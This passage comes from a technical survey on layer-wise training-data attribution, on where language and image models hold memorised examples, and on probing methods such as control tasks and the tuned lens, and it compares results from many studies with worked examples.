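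The BERT experiments compared the embeddings with the last layer but left out the layers between them. Yeh and colleagues also limited their criticism of the last layer to models whose layers are all trained to produce a single classification score.

### A comparison across all the layers

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra included the middle layers. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests that includes judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. For each task, they took up to 4,500 training examples, flipped 20% of the labels and fine-tuned the model with LoRA. They then scored the examples separately using the embeddings, each quarter of the attention layers, and the classification head, which is the final part that produces the answer. They removed the 30% with the lowest scores and retrained, running every setting with ten random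 seeds.

Besides TracIn and DataInf, they used cosine similarity, which divides the product of two gradients by their lengths so that examples with large gradients don't dominate. The best layers varied by model:

| Model | Attention layers | Best layers for scoring, counted from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 24 | 18–23 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0–13 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 0–15 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16 | 0–7, but no better than random removal |

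On Mistral, the best layers beat the worst by 10–15%, and the worst was usually the classification head. Vitel and Chhabra therefore agree with Yeh and colleagues about the last layer, but not about the first. They found that embeddings did have the least cancellation in every model they measured, but that cancellation was a poor predictor of the retrained model's accuracy, with correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 for individual groups of layers.

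They also give a theoretical reason why cancellation can be useful. If a mislabelled example and a clean one push a weight in opposite directions, their effects cancel, but this opposition distinguishes the two examples, and leaving out the weight would lose that information.

The two studies ran slightly different tests. Yeh and colleagues removed a small set of examples chosen for one test item, whereas Vitel and Chhabra removed nearly a third of the data to improve overall accuracy. Embeddings could work well for finding examples similar to a particular sentence but only moderately well for cleaning a whole dataset.

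For Llama, no combination of layer and scoring method in the main experiments beat deleting 30% of the examples at random, even those that removed many of the wrong labels. A later experiment did better with cosine similarity and scores from one LoRA matrix in layer 8 or 9. But Vitel and Chhabra chose those layers because scores from them had identified the most flipped labels. Someone cleaning real data couldn't choose layers this way, because they wouldn't know which labels were wrong. The later experiment also worked only after Vitel and Chhabra changed how they combined the scores.

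### How averaging hides disagreement

Researchers usually average the scores over layers and validation examples. If a training example's score is harmful at one layer and helpful at another, the average can be close to zero. A single very large score can also outweigh many small ones. Vitel and Chhabra found that the same training examples often ranked quite differently at early, middle and late layers, so these problems with averaging matter in practice.

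Their alternative is a form of voting. For each layer and each validation example, the example with the lowest score gets *k* votes for removal, the next lowest gets *k* − 1, and so on down to zero. The examples with the most votes are removed. With three layers and *k* = 2, voting can give a different result from averaging:

| Example | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Average score | Votes for removal |
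|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.83 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |

Voting removes A because A has the lowest score in two of the three layers. Averaging removes B instead, because one large score raises A's average above B's.

On Mistral, replacing averaging with voting moved TracIn on the classification head from 12th to joint first in the ranking of settings. On RoBERTa, the same setting rose from 10th to second. The head's gradients contained useful information that averaging had hidden. However, voting made cosine similarity perform worse. A claim that one layer gives better scores than another holds only for a particular way of combining the scores.

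### Rewording the test and rating the layers

Influence scores can also depend on how the test examples are worded. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) ranked a large pool of instruction examples by how closely their gradients matched those of a target benchmark, then selected the top 5% for training instead of removing data. They then slightly reworded or reformatted the benchmark questions, without changing their content, and ranked the pool again.

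The selections changed a great deal. When Gu and colleagues used LESS, a standard method that uses gradients from all the layers, with Qwen3-4B and the GSM8K mathematics problems, only 13% of the examples that appeared in either selection appeared in both.

They then looked for a layer with large gradients that changed little when the wording changed. For every benchmark, this layer was in the middle of the network, between layers 12 and 16 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and between layers 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Using that layer alone raised the average overlap for LLaMA from 48% to 56%. The models trained on the resulting data selections did better on average than those trained on selections from LESS or TracIn.

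Gu and colleagues chose the layer partly for its stability, which explains some of the added stability. But their criterion did not favour the middle of the network, so the result gives some independent support to Grosse and colleagues' finding that influence in the middle layers follows the wording less closely. With an overlap of 56%, the wording could still matter a lot.

*LayerIF* treats high influence as a sign that a layer is undertrained. One experiment tested these ratings by giving more LoRA modules to the layers of Mistral 7B rated most undertrained. Average accuracy on five tasks was 82.27%, compared with 80.97% for the best allocation not based on the data.

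A second experiment removed half of the model's weights, using the influence ratings to set how many to remove from each layer. The reported gain of 0.90% is over another method of dividing the cuts between layers. Cutting every layer by the same proportion gave 60.45% accuracy, compared with 60.61% using the ratings, so the ratings added very little.

The ratings also depend heavily on the scoring method. When the *LayerIF* team replaced DataInf with TracIn, the correlation between the two sets of allocations ranged from −0.69 to 0.44 across the five tasks. They conclude that TracIn doesn't capture how well a layer is trained. That may be right, but the small gains in accuracy are not strong evidence that DataInf does either. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) argues more generally that a single type of attribution method may give an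 incomplete view of what the data did, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make.

### Removing a construction or a fact from pretraining

Removing a construction or fact from the pretraining data allows a more natural test than flipping labels. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with pairs of GPT-2-type models, one trained with the construction or fact and one without it, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They first used the second model in each pair to check that the removal had worked. For words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative context, accuracy in the largest setting fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

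They then searched 5 million sentences for the ten most influential and checked whether these contained the relevant property. For facts, the search also included the removed sentences. With the best method, about half of the ten contained the property for words like "anymore" and for questions like "Which girls ran?" A keyword search did just as well on those questions. For reflexives such as "himself", it found the right construction every time, and no influence method came close.

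Many of the other influential sentences were relevant in some way. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", since it also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. A score based only on exact matches would count that sentence as a mistake.

For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both of the things the fact connects. About a fifth of the top sentences for the model trained on Wikipedia had no main verb, like the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had scaled all the gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

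The removal may be more informative about depth of learning than the influence scores. The Wikipedia model answered correctly for roughly 660 of 3,221 facts. For each of these, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both things the fact connects, and for rarer names, sentences that mentioned only one. The retrained model got only 261 of these facts wrong and still answered correctly for about 400.

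The filter could have missed some sentences, such as those that use an unusual name for a place. The test also asked the model to choose from a fixed list of answers, and a model can often choose correctly from a general sense of which names go together. Removing the evidence and retraining helps separate such guesses from facts the model learned from the removed sentences.

The study used influence scores for the whole model, so it can't show which layers give the best results. It also trained only one model per setting, although influence estimates vary with the random choices in training.

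### Tracing a single component to its data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* narrows the question from a layer to one component. Its main example is the induction head, which makes "B" more likely after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The method uses the influence formula but includes only the weights *θ*<sub>h</sub> of the chosen head, and it replaces the usual query with a measure *f* of how well the head does its job.

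$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L}(z)^{\top}\,\hat{H}_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

The researchers tested the scores on four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Pythia's developers released its checkpoints and the order of its training data, so researchers can replay the part of training in which induction heads form. They selected up to 10% of the examples with the highest influence and either ignored their gradients or inserted extra copies. Ignoring the gradients delayed the formation of induction heads, and adding copies sped it up. The same changes to randomly chosen examples had no such effect.

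A person looking for relevant documents would probably have skipped most of these examples, because many were repetitive LaTeX or XML and some were meaningless strings repeated over and over. Yet they helped form heads that the model uses on ordinary text. When the researchers changed how fast the heads formed, the model's ability to use earlier context in Wikipedia articles changed too.

The influential examples had a much larger effect on when the heads formed than on whether they formed. Models trained with and without these examples eventually reached similar scores, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples during the critical period. Models can learn repetition from many different texts, so they don't depend on any small set.

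This is stronger evidence about one part of a network than most layer-wise tests provide, because the researchers measured the component directly after retraining. It still leaves out the effects training data could have on an induction head by changing earlier components it relies on, such as heads that attend to the previous token. For the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, the researchers only inspected the most influential texts and did not retrain.

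### Influence can change sign during training

An influence score for a finished model gives each pair of examples one number. But Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the same example can help at one stage of training and do harm at another.

A two-layer network was trained to list the features of things such as dogs, sparrows and pines. It first learned to separate animals from plants. During that stage, training on "dog" improved its performance on "sparrow", because both are animals. When it then began to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made its performance on "sparrow" worse.

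To explain the pattern, Lee and colleagues treat influence as a measure of how the losses on two examples vary together across nearby settings of the weights. When the network is moving from one solution to another, the influence has an extra term:

$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

Here *p* is the probability of the old solution, and the two Δs are the differences in average loss between the solutions for examples *i* and *j*. The Δs have the same sign if both examples benefit from the new solution, in which case each example helps the other, and opposite signs if only one benefits, in which case each hurts the other. The term is largest halfway through the change, when *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, and falls to 0.09 when *p* is 0.9. So influence should peak while a network is reorganising what it has learned.

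When Lee and colleagues retrained the small network without "dog" in the data, the losses on the other items rose and fell over time much as the estimates predicted. They also removed items for only short periods and found that the removal had the largest effect when the estimated influence was at its peak. In language models, they found that the influence between tokens with structural roles, such as delimiters, changed suddenly at known transitions in training.

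A retraining test that removes an example from start to finish measures the sum of these effects, so an example that helped early and did harm later could come out near zero. Someone learning a domain also tends to need broad distinctions before fine ones, and a score taken at the end of training might reflect only the fine ones. Timing matters less for some abilities, though. In the experiments on induction heads, influential examples from much earlier or later in training worked about as well as those from the period when the heads formed.

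### Why a useful layer need not be where learning happened

Part of a model can give useful influence scores without having learned anything about the task during fine-tuning. Vitel and Chhabra kept the word embeddings frozen during fine-tuning and calculated gradients for them only afterwards, so the embeddings can't have learned anything about the task. For RoBERTa-Large, the embeddings were nevertheless the best place to calculate TracIn scores. Their gradients were useful because they had passed back through layers that did change. The results from Mistral therefore don't show that the model learned the GLUE tasks in its first 16 layers.

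The best layers for scoring also depend on what the scores are used for. After using the scores to look for wrong labels, the researchers tested whether the most influential training examples belonged to the same category as the test example, such as the same type of mathematics problem. For both Qwen and Mistral, the best results now tended to come from around layers 20 to 24, and the early layers did badly. If the best layer for scoring were where a model keeps what it has learned, it should not depend so much on how the scores are used.

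Finding every wrong label would still be little evidence of deep integration, because the method can work just as well on a model that relies on a verbal cue. Suppose that nearly every positive film review in a dataset contains the word "great". A model that had learned only this cue would still produce an unusual gradient for a negatively labelled review containing "great". The scores would flag the review, and deleting it would raise accuracy on other reviews with the same pattern.

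## Where memorised training examples are held

If someone randomly labels a photograph of a frog "truck", a network can't work out that label from general knowledge of frogs or trucks. It must rely on something particular to that photograph, which is no use for labelling any other image. Memorising such an example is therefore about the clearest case of shallow learning. If shallow learning happened in particular layers, it should be possible to identify them by finding where memorised examples are held.

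Early work on image classifiers suggested that memorised training examples are held in the last few layers. Later experiments found memorised labels spread through the network, and studies of memorised text have since pointed to both the lower and the upper layers.

### Rewinding layers of image classifiers

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers after randomly reassigning some of the labels (half of them in several runs). They kept training until most of the networks had fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. The early layers still grouped mislabelled images with others of their true class, so a frog labelled "truck" was grouped with other frogs. Only the later layers grouped images by their assigned labels.

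To check this, they used layer rewinding, which resets one layer of a trained network to its weights from an earlier point in training and leaves the other layers unchanged. When they rewound the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network, the network's accuracy on new images recovered to more than 90% of the best level it had reached during training. Rewinding an early layer did not produce this recovery.

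They also explained why networks memorise late in training. Correctly labelled images of frogs have features in common, so their gradients add up, while the gradients of images that share only a random label mostly cancel at first. The network therefore learns the general pattern before it memorises the exceptions.

Accuracy on new images is an indirect measure of memorisation, though. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) mislabelled 10% of the images in three small datasets, trained two convolutional networks and a small vision transformer on them, and measured directly how many of the wrong labels a network still gave. In their rewinding experiments, the networks had learned fewer than 20% of the wrong labels by the 30th of 50 passes through the data. Rewinding one of the last layers to before that point had little effect, although it should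 have erased most of the wrong labels if the last layers held them. The layers that did matter varied with the architecture, and were mostly the same ones that the network needed for correctly labelled images.

Rewinding has a weakness, because an old layer may no longer fit the layers around it. Maini and colleagues therefore also reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the rest of the network and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels it had learned, even though the retrained layer had not been trained on them. The other layers must already have contained enough information to produce those labels.

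This test is conclusive only when the wrong labels come back. If they don't, the layer may have held them, or retraining may have found a different solution that fits the correct labels equally well. With one layer of a network for handwritten digits, the share of wrong labels rose above 70% during retraining but ended below 10%.

The gradients also suggest that memorisation involved the whole network. Mislabelled images made up a tenth of the data but contributed about as much gradient as all the other images combined, in similar proportion across layers. While the network was memorising, the two groups pushed the weights in nearly opposite directions at every layer.

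The two studies used different networks and different proportions of wrong labels, so both results could be correct. But they show that image classifiers do not always memorise examples in their last layers.

### Swapping layers in language models

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, ran similar experiments on text. They fine-tuned four small language models, each with 12 layers, on 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In each task they changed 15% of the labels at random. They also trained a second copy of each model on the original labels, with the same random seed.

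The twins made it possible to swap layers between models. Suppose layers 3 to 5 of the twin replace the same layers in the model that memorised wrong labels. If that model then stops giving the wrong labels but still gives the right ones, those layers probably mattered for memorisation. The swaps did little other damage, as the average error on correctly labelled examples was 0.3%.

For most combinations of model and task, replacing or retraining any one layer removed less than 15% of the memorised labels. Dankers and Titov looked closely at two tasks in one of the models, OPT-125m, and found that fully undoing the memorisation required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers.

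Early layers mattered more for memorisation overall, especially in tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The better a model handled new examples of a task, the later the layers that mattered. In a larger model with 24 layers, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

Dankers and Titov tracked the internal representations of mislabelled examples. These started near examples of their true class and moved gradually towards their assigned class. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped this movement for every task, but replacing the top six stopped it for only a few. A change in an early layer affects all the later ones, so the early layers may be the best place to intervene even if they don't hold most of the memorised information.

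Dankers and Titov also tested their methods on models in which the wrong labels could change only two known layers. Swapping and retraining nearly always identified a correct layer. The layer ranked highest by gradients or probes was correct a little over 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for a random guess. Much of the evidence on memorised text comes from gradients, so it deserves some caution.

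### Following memorised text through training

Random labels are artificial, but language models also memorise real text. A common test gives a model 32 tokens from a training document and checks whether the model reproduces the next 32 exactly.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced how the Pythia models come to memorise such texts. They extended ExPLAIND, the method used to track influence through the pretraining of EuroLLM. It starts from the change in the loss on a text *x* over one training step *s*:

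$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x)-\ell(\theta_s;x)=-\sum_{\rho}\Phi_s(x)^{\top}u_s^{\rho}$$

Each *u* is the part of the step that comes from one source *ρ*. The source can be a training text, momentum carried over from earlier steps, or weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights at every step. Φ is the gradient of the loss on *x*, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones.

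Using the average gradient over the step makes the equation exact. Suppose a model has a single weight *θ* and a loss of *θ*², and a step moves the weight from 3 to 1. The loss falls from 9 to 1, a change of −8. The gradient is 6 at the start of the step and 2 at the end. Multiplying the starting gradient by the step of −2 would predict a change of −12, but the average gradient of 4 gives −8. If one document lowered the weight by 3 and another raised it by 1, their shares of the change are −12 and +4, which also add up to −8.

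Each share then splits into three factors:

$$-\Phi_s(x)^{\top}u_s^{\rho}=-\lVert\Phi_s(x)\rVert\;\lVert u_s^{\rho}\rVert\;\cos(\Phi_s(x),u_s^{\rho})$$

The first factor is how sensitive the text's loss is to changes in the weights, and the second is the size of the update. The third is alignment, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the update lowers the loss on *x*.

The product of Φ and *u* is a sum over individual weights, so it can be split into a sum for each layer. Unlike the layer-wise split of an influence function, this split doesn't require treating the layers as independent. A layer's share still depends on the other layers, because Φ is averaged over a path along which all the layers change together.

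Eichin and colleagues compared memorised texts with control texts that the models could not recite. The most telling measure was self-alignment, the alignment between a text's gradient and the update from training on that same text. This is less than 1 because the training algorithm rescales the gradient of each weight according to its recent size. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the results were:

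| Text | Copies in the training data | Typical self-alignment | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised, often repeated | More than 5 | 0.3–0.4 | Increasingly negative |
| Memorised, rare | 5 or fewer | 0.25 | Near 0 |
| Not memorised | Both kinds | 0.18 | Near 0 |

The last column suggests that some texts need many repetitions because training on other data keeps weakening the model's memory of them, and each new copy restores it. Rare texts that the model memorises seem to depend on directions in the weights that training on other data mostly does not change.

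Self-alignment and the sensitivity of memorised texts to weight changes were both highest in the lower layers. Among the component types, the MLPs contributed most, roughly twice as much as they did for the control texts. Training on other data also weakened the often-repeated texts most in the lower layers.

Memorisation also began early in training. The loss on often-repeated texts had diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on rare ones by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80% of the memorised tokens correctly. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off around the same time, so the model was memorising texts while it was still learning general patterns of English.

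### Removing selected weights

Eichin and colleagues tested whether the decomposition had found weights that matter by setting those with the strongest memorising influence to zero. They left out the embeddings, which had received the largest updates of any part of the model, but where removing weights damaged ordinary predictions as much as memorised ones.

Elsewhere in the network, zeroing about one weight in 5,000, selected using scores from the first 2,000 steps, removed nearly all exact recall from the finished model. With scores from later in training, zeroing one in 50,000 was enough. The smaller interventions raised the loss on control texts by less than 0.1. Most of the selected weights were in attention layers, although self-alignment had been highest in the MLPs.

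In models with up to 1 billion parameters, removing a single attention head was enough to stop the model reproducing most memorised texts. Zeroing one head in the first layer left only 6 of 64 intact. It also raised the loss on control texts by about 0.25, meaning the probability of the correct next token fell by roughly a fifth. The head therefore clearly does more than reproduce memorised texts. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, no single head tested had the same effect.

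Exact recall is also easy to disrupt. If an intervention changes each token independently with a probability of one in ten, only about 3% of 32-token passages will be reproduced without an error. A component can therefore be essential for word-for-word recall of a passage without storing any of it.

The decomposition is exact for a single update, but the updates in this study were simulated. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints only at intervals and did not release the internal state of the training algorithm. Eichin and colleagues took a batch of training data, inserted the texts they were studying and calculated the effect of one training step from each checkpoint. They left out momentum and estimated the rescaling of the gradients. They also used only 32 texts of each kind per model, and the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters.

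### Disagreement over the layers that hold memorised text

An earlier study of a much smaller model also pointed to the lower layers. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found 442 passages that GPT-Neo 125M could continue exactly for 50 tokens. The gradients for these passages were more concentrated in the lower layers than the gradients for other passages. One attention head in layer 1 stood out, and it attended mainly to rare words, which could help the model recognise a particular passage.

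Stoehr and colleagues then trained the model to forget the passages, changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed more of the memorised text than changing every weight did, and it did less damage to other text. Changing a random 0.1% of the weights didn't work.

They also replaced single tokens in the opening of each passage. In one case, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the continuation made the model miss 45 of the 50 tokens it had previously got right. The altered continuations were mostly still fluent. On average, though, these replacements changed memorised continuations less than they changed ordinary ones.

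Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reached the opposite conclusion, that attention in the upper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation. They bypassed the attention in one layer at a time, so that each position in that layer received information only from itself. In a 24-layer version of GPT-Neo, bypassing a layer in the last quarter of the network sharply reduced exact recall and barely changed the scores on standard benchmarks. The pattern was similar in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, but the larger models lost less of their memorised text.

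The experiment can't rule out storage in the lower layers. Bypassing attention there also stopped the models from reciting memorised text, but it made their output incoherent and reduced their benchmark scores to chance. A model in that state can't recite anything, wherever the text is stored. Menta and colleagues also prove that changes in lower layers may grow as they pass through the network. This helps explain the collapse but provides little evidence of where the text is stored.

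They didn't test the MLPs either. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on new sequences with all its attention weights frozen. When a sequence appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model still memorised about 40 tokens of it on average, roughly 80% as many as with no weights frozen. When a sequence appeared once in every 50,000 examples, the model could not memorise it. So a model can store a frequent text mostly in its MLPs and reproduce it using attention learned from other data. Bypassing that attention could stop the model from reproducing the text even though the text was still stored.

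Influence functions add to the disagreement, since they give famous quotations their highest scores in the upper layers. The main results differ in what they measure:

| Evidence | What it measures | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores for quotations | How more weight on a document would change the finished model, in MLPs only | Upper |
| Stoehr and colleagues | Gradients for memorised passages in the finished model | Lower |
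| Menta and colleagues | Loss of recall without one layer's attention | Upper |
| Eichin and colleagues | Effect of simulated training steps on memorised texts | Lower |

### Two proposed explanations

The studies may have looked at different kinds of memorised text. A model can continue "2, 4, 6, 8" correctly without having memorised anything, and the same is true of some computer code. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) divides the texts that a model can continue exactly into "guessed" texts, whose continuation the model could largely work out from the opening, and "recalled" texts, which are all the rest.

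Dentan and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks to classify texts as guessed, recalled or non-memorised, using a Pythia model's attention patterns. The networks scored at least 89% on every category, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. With an older set of categories that also separated frequent from rare texts, the lowest category score was 64.7%. Guessed texts stood out mainly for patterns in the lower layers, such as links between repeated phrases, while recalled texts stood out for links between neighbouring tokens in the final layers.

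On this account, Stoehr and colleagues located memorisation in the lower layers because the model had guessed many of their passages rather than recalled them. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages were code. The upper layers that Menta and colleagues bypassed would be the ones that matter for recalled texts.

The results from Eichin and colleagues count against this as a full explanation. They removed code and repetitive passages from their data, which should have excluded many of the guesses, and the lower layers still ranked highest. Their filter differed from the definition in *Guess or Recall?*, so some predictable texts may have remained, although most of the remaining texts were ordinary English.

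Another difficulty comes from Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, in which about three-quarters of the text memorised by three Pythia models was code, mathematics or something similarly structured. If the Pythia texts in the bypassing experiments had a similar mix, the models probably guessed many of them. Recall should then have dropped less sharply than it did when the upper layers lost attention.

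The attention evidence is also indirect because the language model may not use the patterns that the other network picked up, which is a limitation of probes too. Dentan and colleagues suggest bypassing attention separately for guessed and recalled texts, which would be a much better test.

The second explanation is that early layers prepare the recall and late layers turn it into output. Chen and colleagues proposed this after comparing 20 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They added noise to the output of the first layer and followed its effects. The later layers partly corrected the disturbance, but less successfully for memorised texts. This suggests that exact recall depends on details that the early layers must compute accurately.

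They also converted each layer's state into next-token probabilities, as though that layer were the last. The probability of the correct token rose slowly at first and then jumped in the late layers. This happened for both memorised and non-memorised texts, although the probabilities were higher for memorised ones. The late jump therefore comes mostly from how these models produce any output.

This explanation fits more of the evidence. Much of the memorising can happen in the weights of the lower layers while attention in the upper layers is still needed to produce the exact words. The explanation also fits the gradual movement of mislabelled examples that Dankers and Titov observed. It may also help explain the influence scores, since extra training on a quotation could adjust the upper layers that turn the recalled quotation into words.

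Chen and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. Swapping early layers between a model that had memorised a text and an otherwise identical model that had not would directly test whether those layers carry the memory, but they did not do this.

The layers involved also depend on the model. Chen and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time and measured how much each mattered for reciting memorised text. The heads that mattered across many kinds of text were most common in the early-to-middle layers of both models they examined, Pythia-12B and OLMo2-13B. In later layers, these heads became steadily rarer in Pythia, but OLMo2 still had a number of them. The distribution of important heads across layers was similar within a model family but often quite different between families. Most studies of memorised text use only Pythia or GPT-Neo, so their layer numbers may not apply to other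 models.

### Whether location separates memorised from general knowledge

A layer could be important for memorisation without being useful for detecting it, because general knowledge might depend on the same layer. To separate memorised content from general knowledge by location, researchers would need to find layers that only one of them depends on. The bypassing experiments come closest to this, because the models lost exact recall but kept most of their benchmark scores. However, reciting 32 tokens without an error is a much stricter test than choosing the right answer from a short list, so the gap between the two results could partly be due to the difference in strictness.

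The image experiments compare the two kinds of learning more fairly, since the task is the same for both. Maini and colleagues removed units from a network one at a time, starting with the most important for a particular image, until the network's prediction for that image changed. The critical units were spread similarly over the layers for mislabelled and correctly labelled images, but changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Removing the critical units for a memorised wrong label also did less harm to the network's other predictions.

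Training can determine where a network memorises examples. Maini and colleagues reserved some units in every layer for general use and assigned each image a small set of the rest, which were active only when the network trained on that image. They trained the network on small photographs, some of them mislabelled, and then switched off all the image-specific units. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. The memorised labels had been held in every layer, but in separate units from most of the general knowledge.

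Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images also fell, from 99.9% to 90.8%. Many of the images the network now got wrong were unusual or ambiguous, and some had been mislabelled in the original dataset. A network may have to memorise an unusual image to classify it correctly, so memorisation and useful knowledge overlap.

The number of critical units is a more promising measure of depth than their location. Counting them is similar to testing whether disabling the component behind one answer also changes related answers. Maini and colleagues used this count to identify mislabelled images. Given one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. A simpler measure, based on how often or how quickly a network forgets an example, scored 93%. Both figures are for random labels in an image classifier. A language model's reliance on a verbal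 cue would be harder to detect this way, because a cue that works for thousands of questions could involve many units and affect many answers.

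## What each layer encodes and whether later layers use it

Work on memorised text shows that a model may need a layer to produce an answer even if it doesn't store the answer there. A layer's activations can also contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Probes test whether information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations or skip the layer and see whether the output changes.

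### How a probe works

To compare layers, researchers train a separate probe on each layer's activations for a set of labelled texts, then test it on new texts. This gives an accuracy for each layer. The simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(A\,h_\ell + b)$$

Here *h* is the activation vector at layer *ℓ*, and *A* and *b* are learned during training. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the approach to studies from 2015 that looked for grammatical and other properties in word vectors.

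Information can often be read more accurately from an earlier layer than from the last one. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares probes on the last layer with probes 60% of the way through the network. For the sentiment of Bulgarian shop reviews, accuracy in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 58.9% at the earlier point and 53.1% at the last layer. For Korean sarcasm, the last layer was more accurate, at 66.8% compared with 58.9%.

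### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe's high score can reflect what the probe learned during its own training instead of what the layer encodes. Activations usually contain enough detail to identify the word the model has just read, so a powerful probe can learn a list of words and their labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb. That label would be right in many sentences even if the layer contained no information about grammar.

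Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from the representation or from the probe's own ability to memorise. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so the probe can only learn the labels by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

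Suppose a probe has to label 100 test words as nouns or verbs, and all of them appeared in its training data. Eighty, such as "oven", always have the same label. The other 20, such as "walk", can be either. Layer A encodes each word's identity but not its role in the sentence. Layer B encodes the role but encodes the word's identity only imprecisely.

| Layer | Fixed words right (of 80) | Variable words right (of 20) | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
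|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 92% | 100% | −8 |
| B | 72 | 18 | 90% | 60% | 30 |

Layer A looks slightly better at grammar when judged by raw accuracy. But layer B is far ahead on selectivity, and its probe is in fact much more accurate on the words whose label depends on the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang found a similar reversal in ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers, when they probed it for 45 parts of speech:

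| Activations from | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The stronger probe gained 0.1 points of accuracy and memorised most of the random labels. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its accuracy but raised its selectivity to 16.6. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity, possibly because individual words are easier to identify closer to the input. By accuracy alone, layer 2 was hardly better than a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors.

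Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a lookup table could solve the control task, and that the task may not look much like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes used activations from a random model, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Control tasks are still a common baseline, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as one.

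Even a highly selective probe can't show that later layers use the information it detects, and neither can the truth probes researchers use on implanted facts.

### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

The logit lens reads a layer without training a probe. It takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer and applies the model's own last step, as if the remaining layers had added nothing:

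$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

*W*<sub>U</sub> is the model's final matrix. Chen, Han and Miyao used the same kind of reading on memorised text.

The logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate layers, assumes that those layers represent information in the same way as the last one, which isn't always true. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the method's top prediction was often the token the model had just read. Their tuned lens first passes each layer's state through a learned linear correction. They train the correction to match the model's final output instead of the right answers, which makes it less likely to learn the task itself.

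They also tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model by erasing directions one at a time from the activations at layer 18 of a small Pythia model. The directions whose erasure most changed the lens's output also tended to be those that most changed the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models. In Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens in English more than 75% of the time after the first layer, but only about a third of the time in the final predictions. Later layers replaced around 80% of these early candidates. When the answer to a factual question had several tokens, as in "New York City", the first token usually emerged at a later layer than the others.

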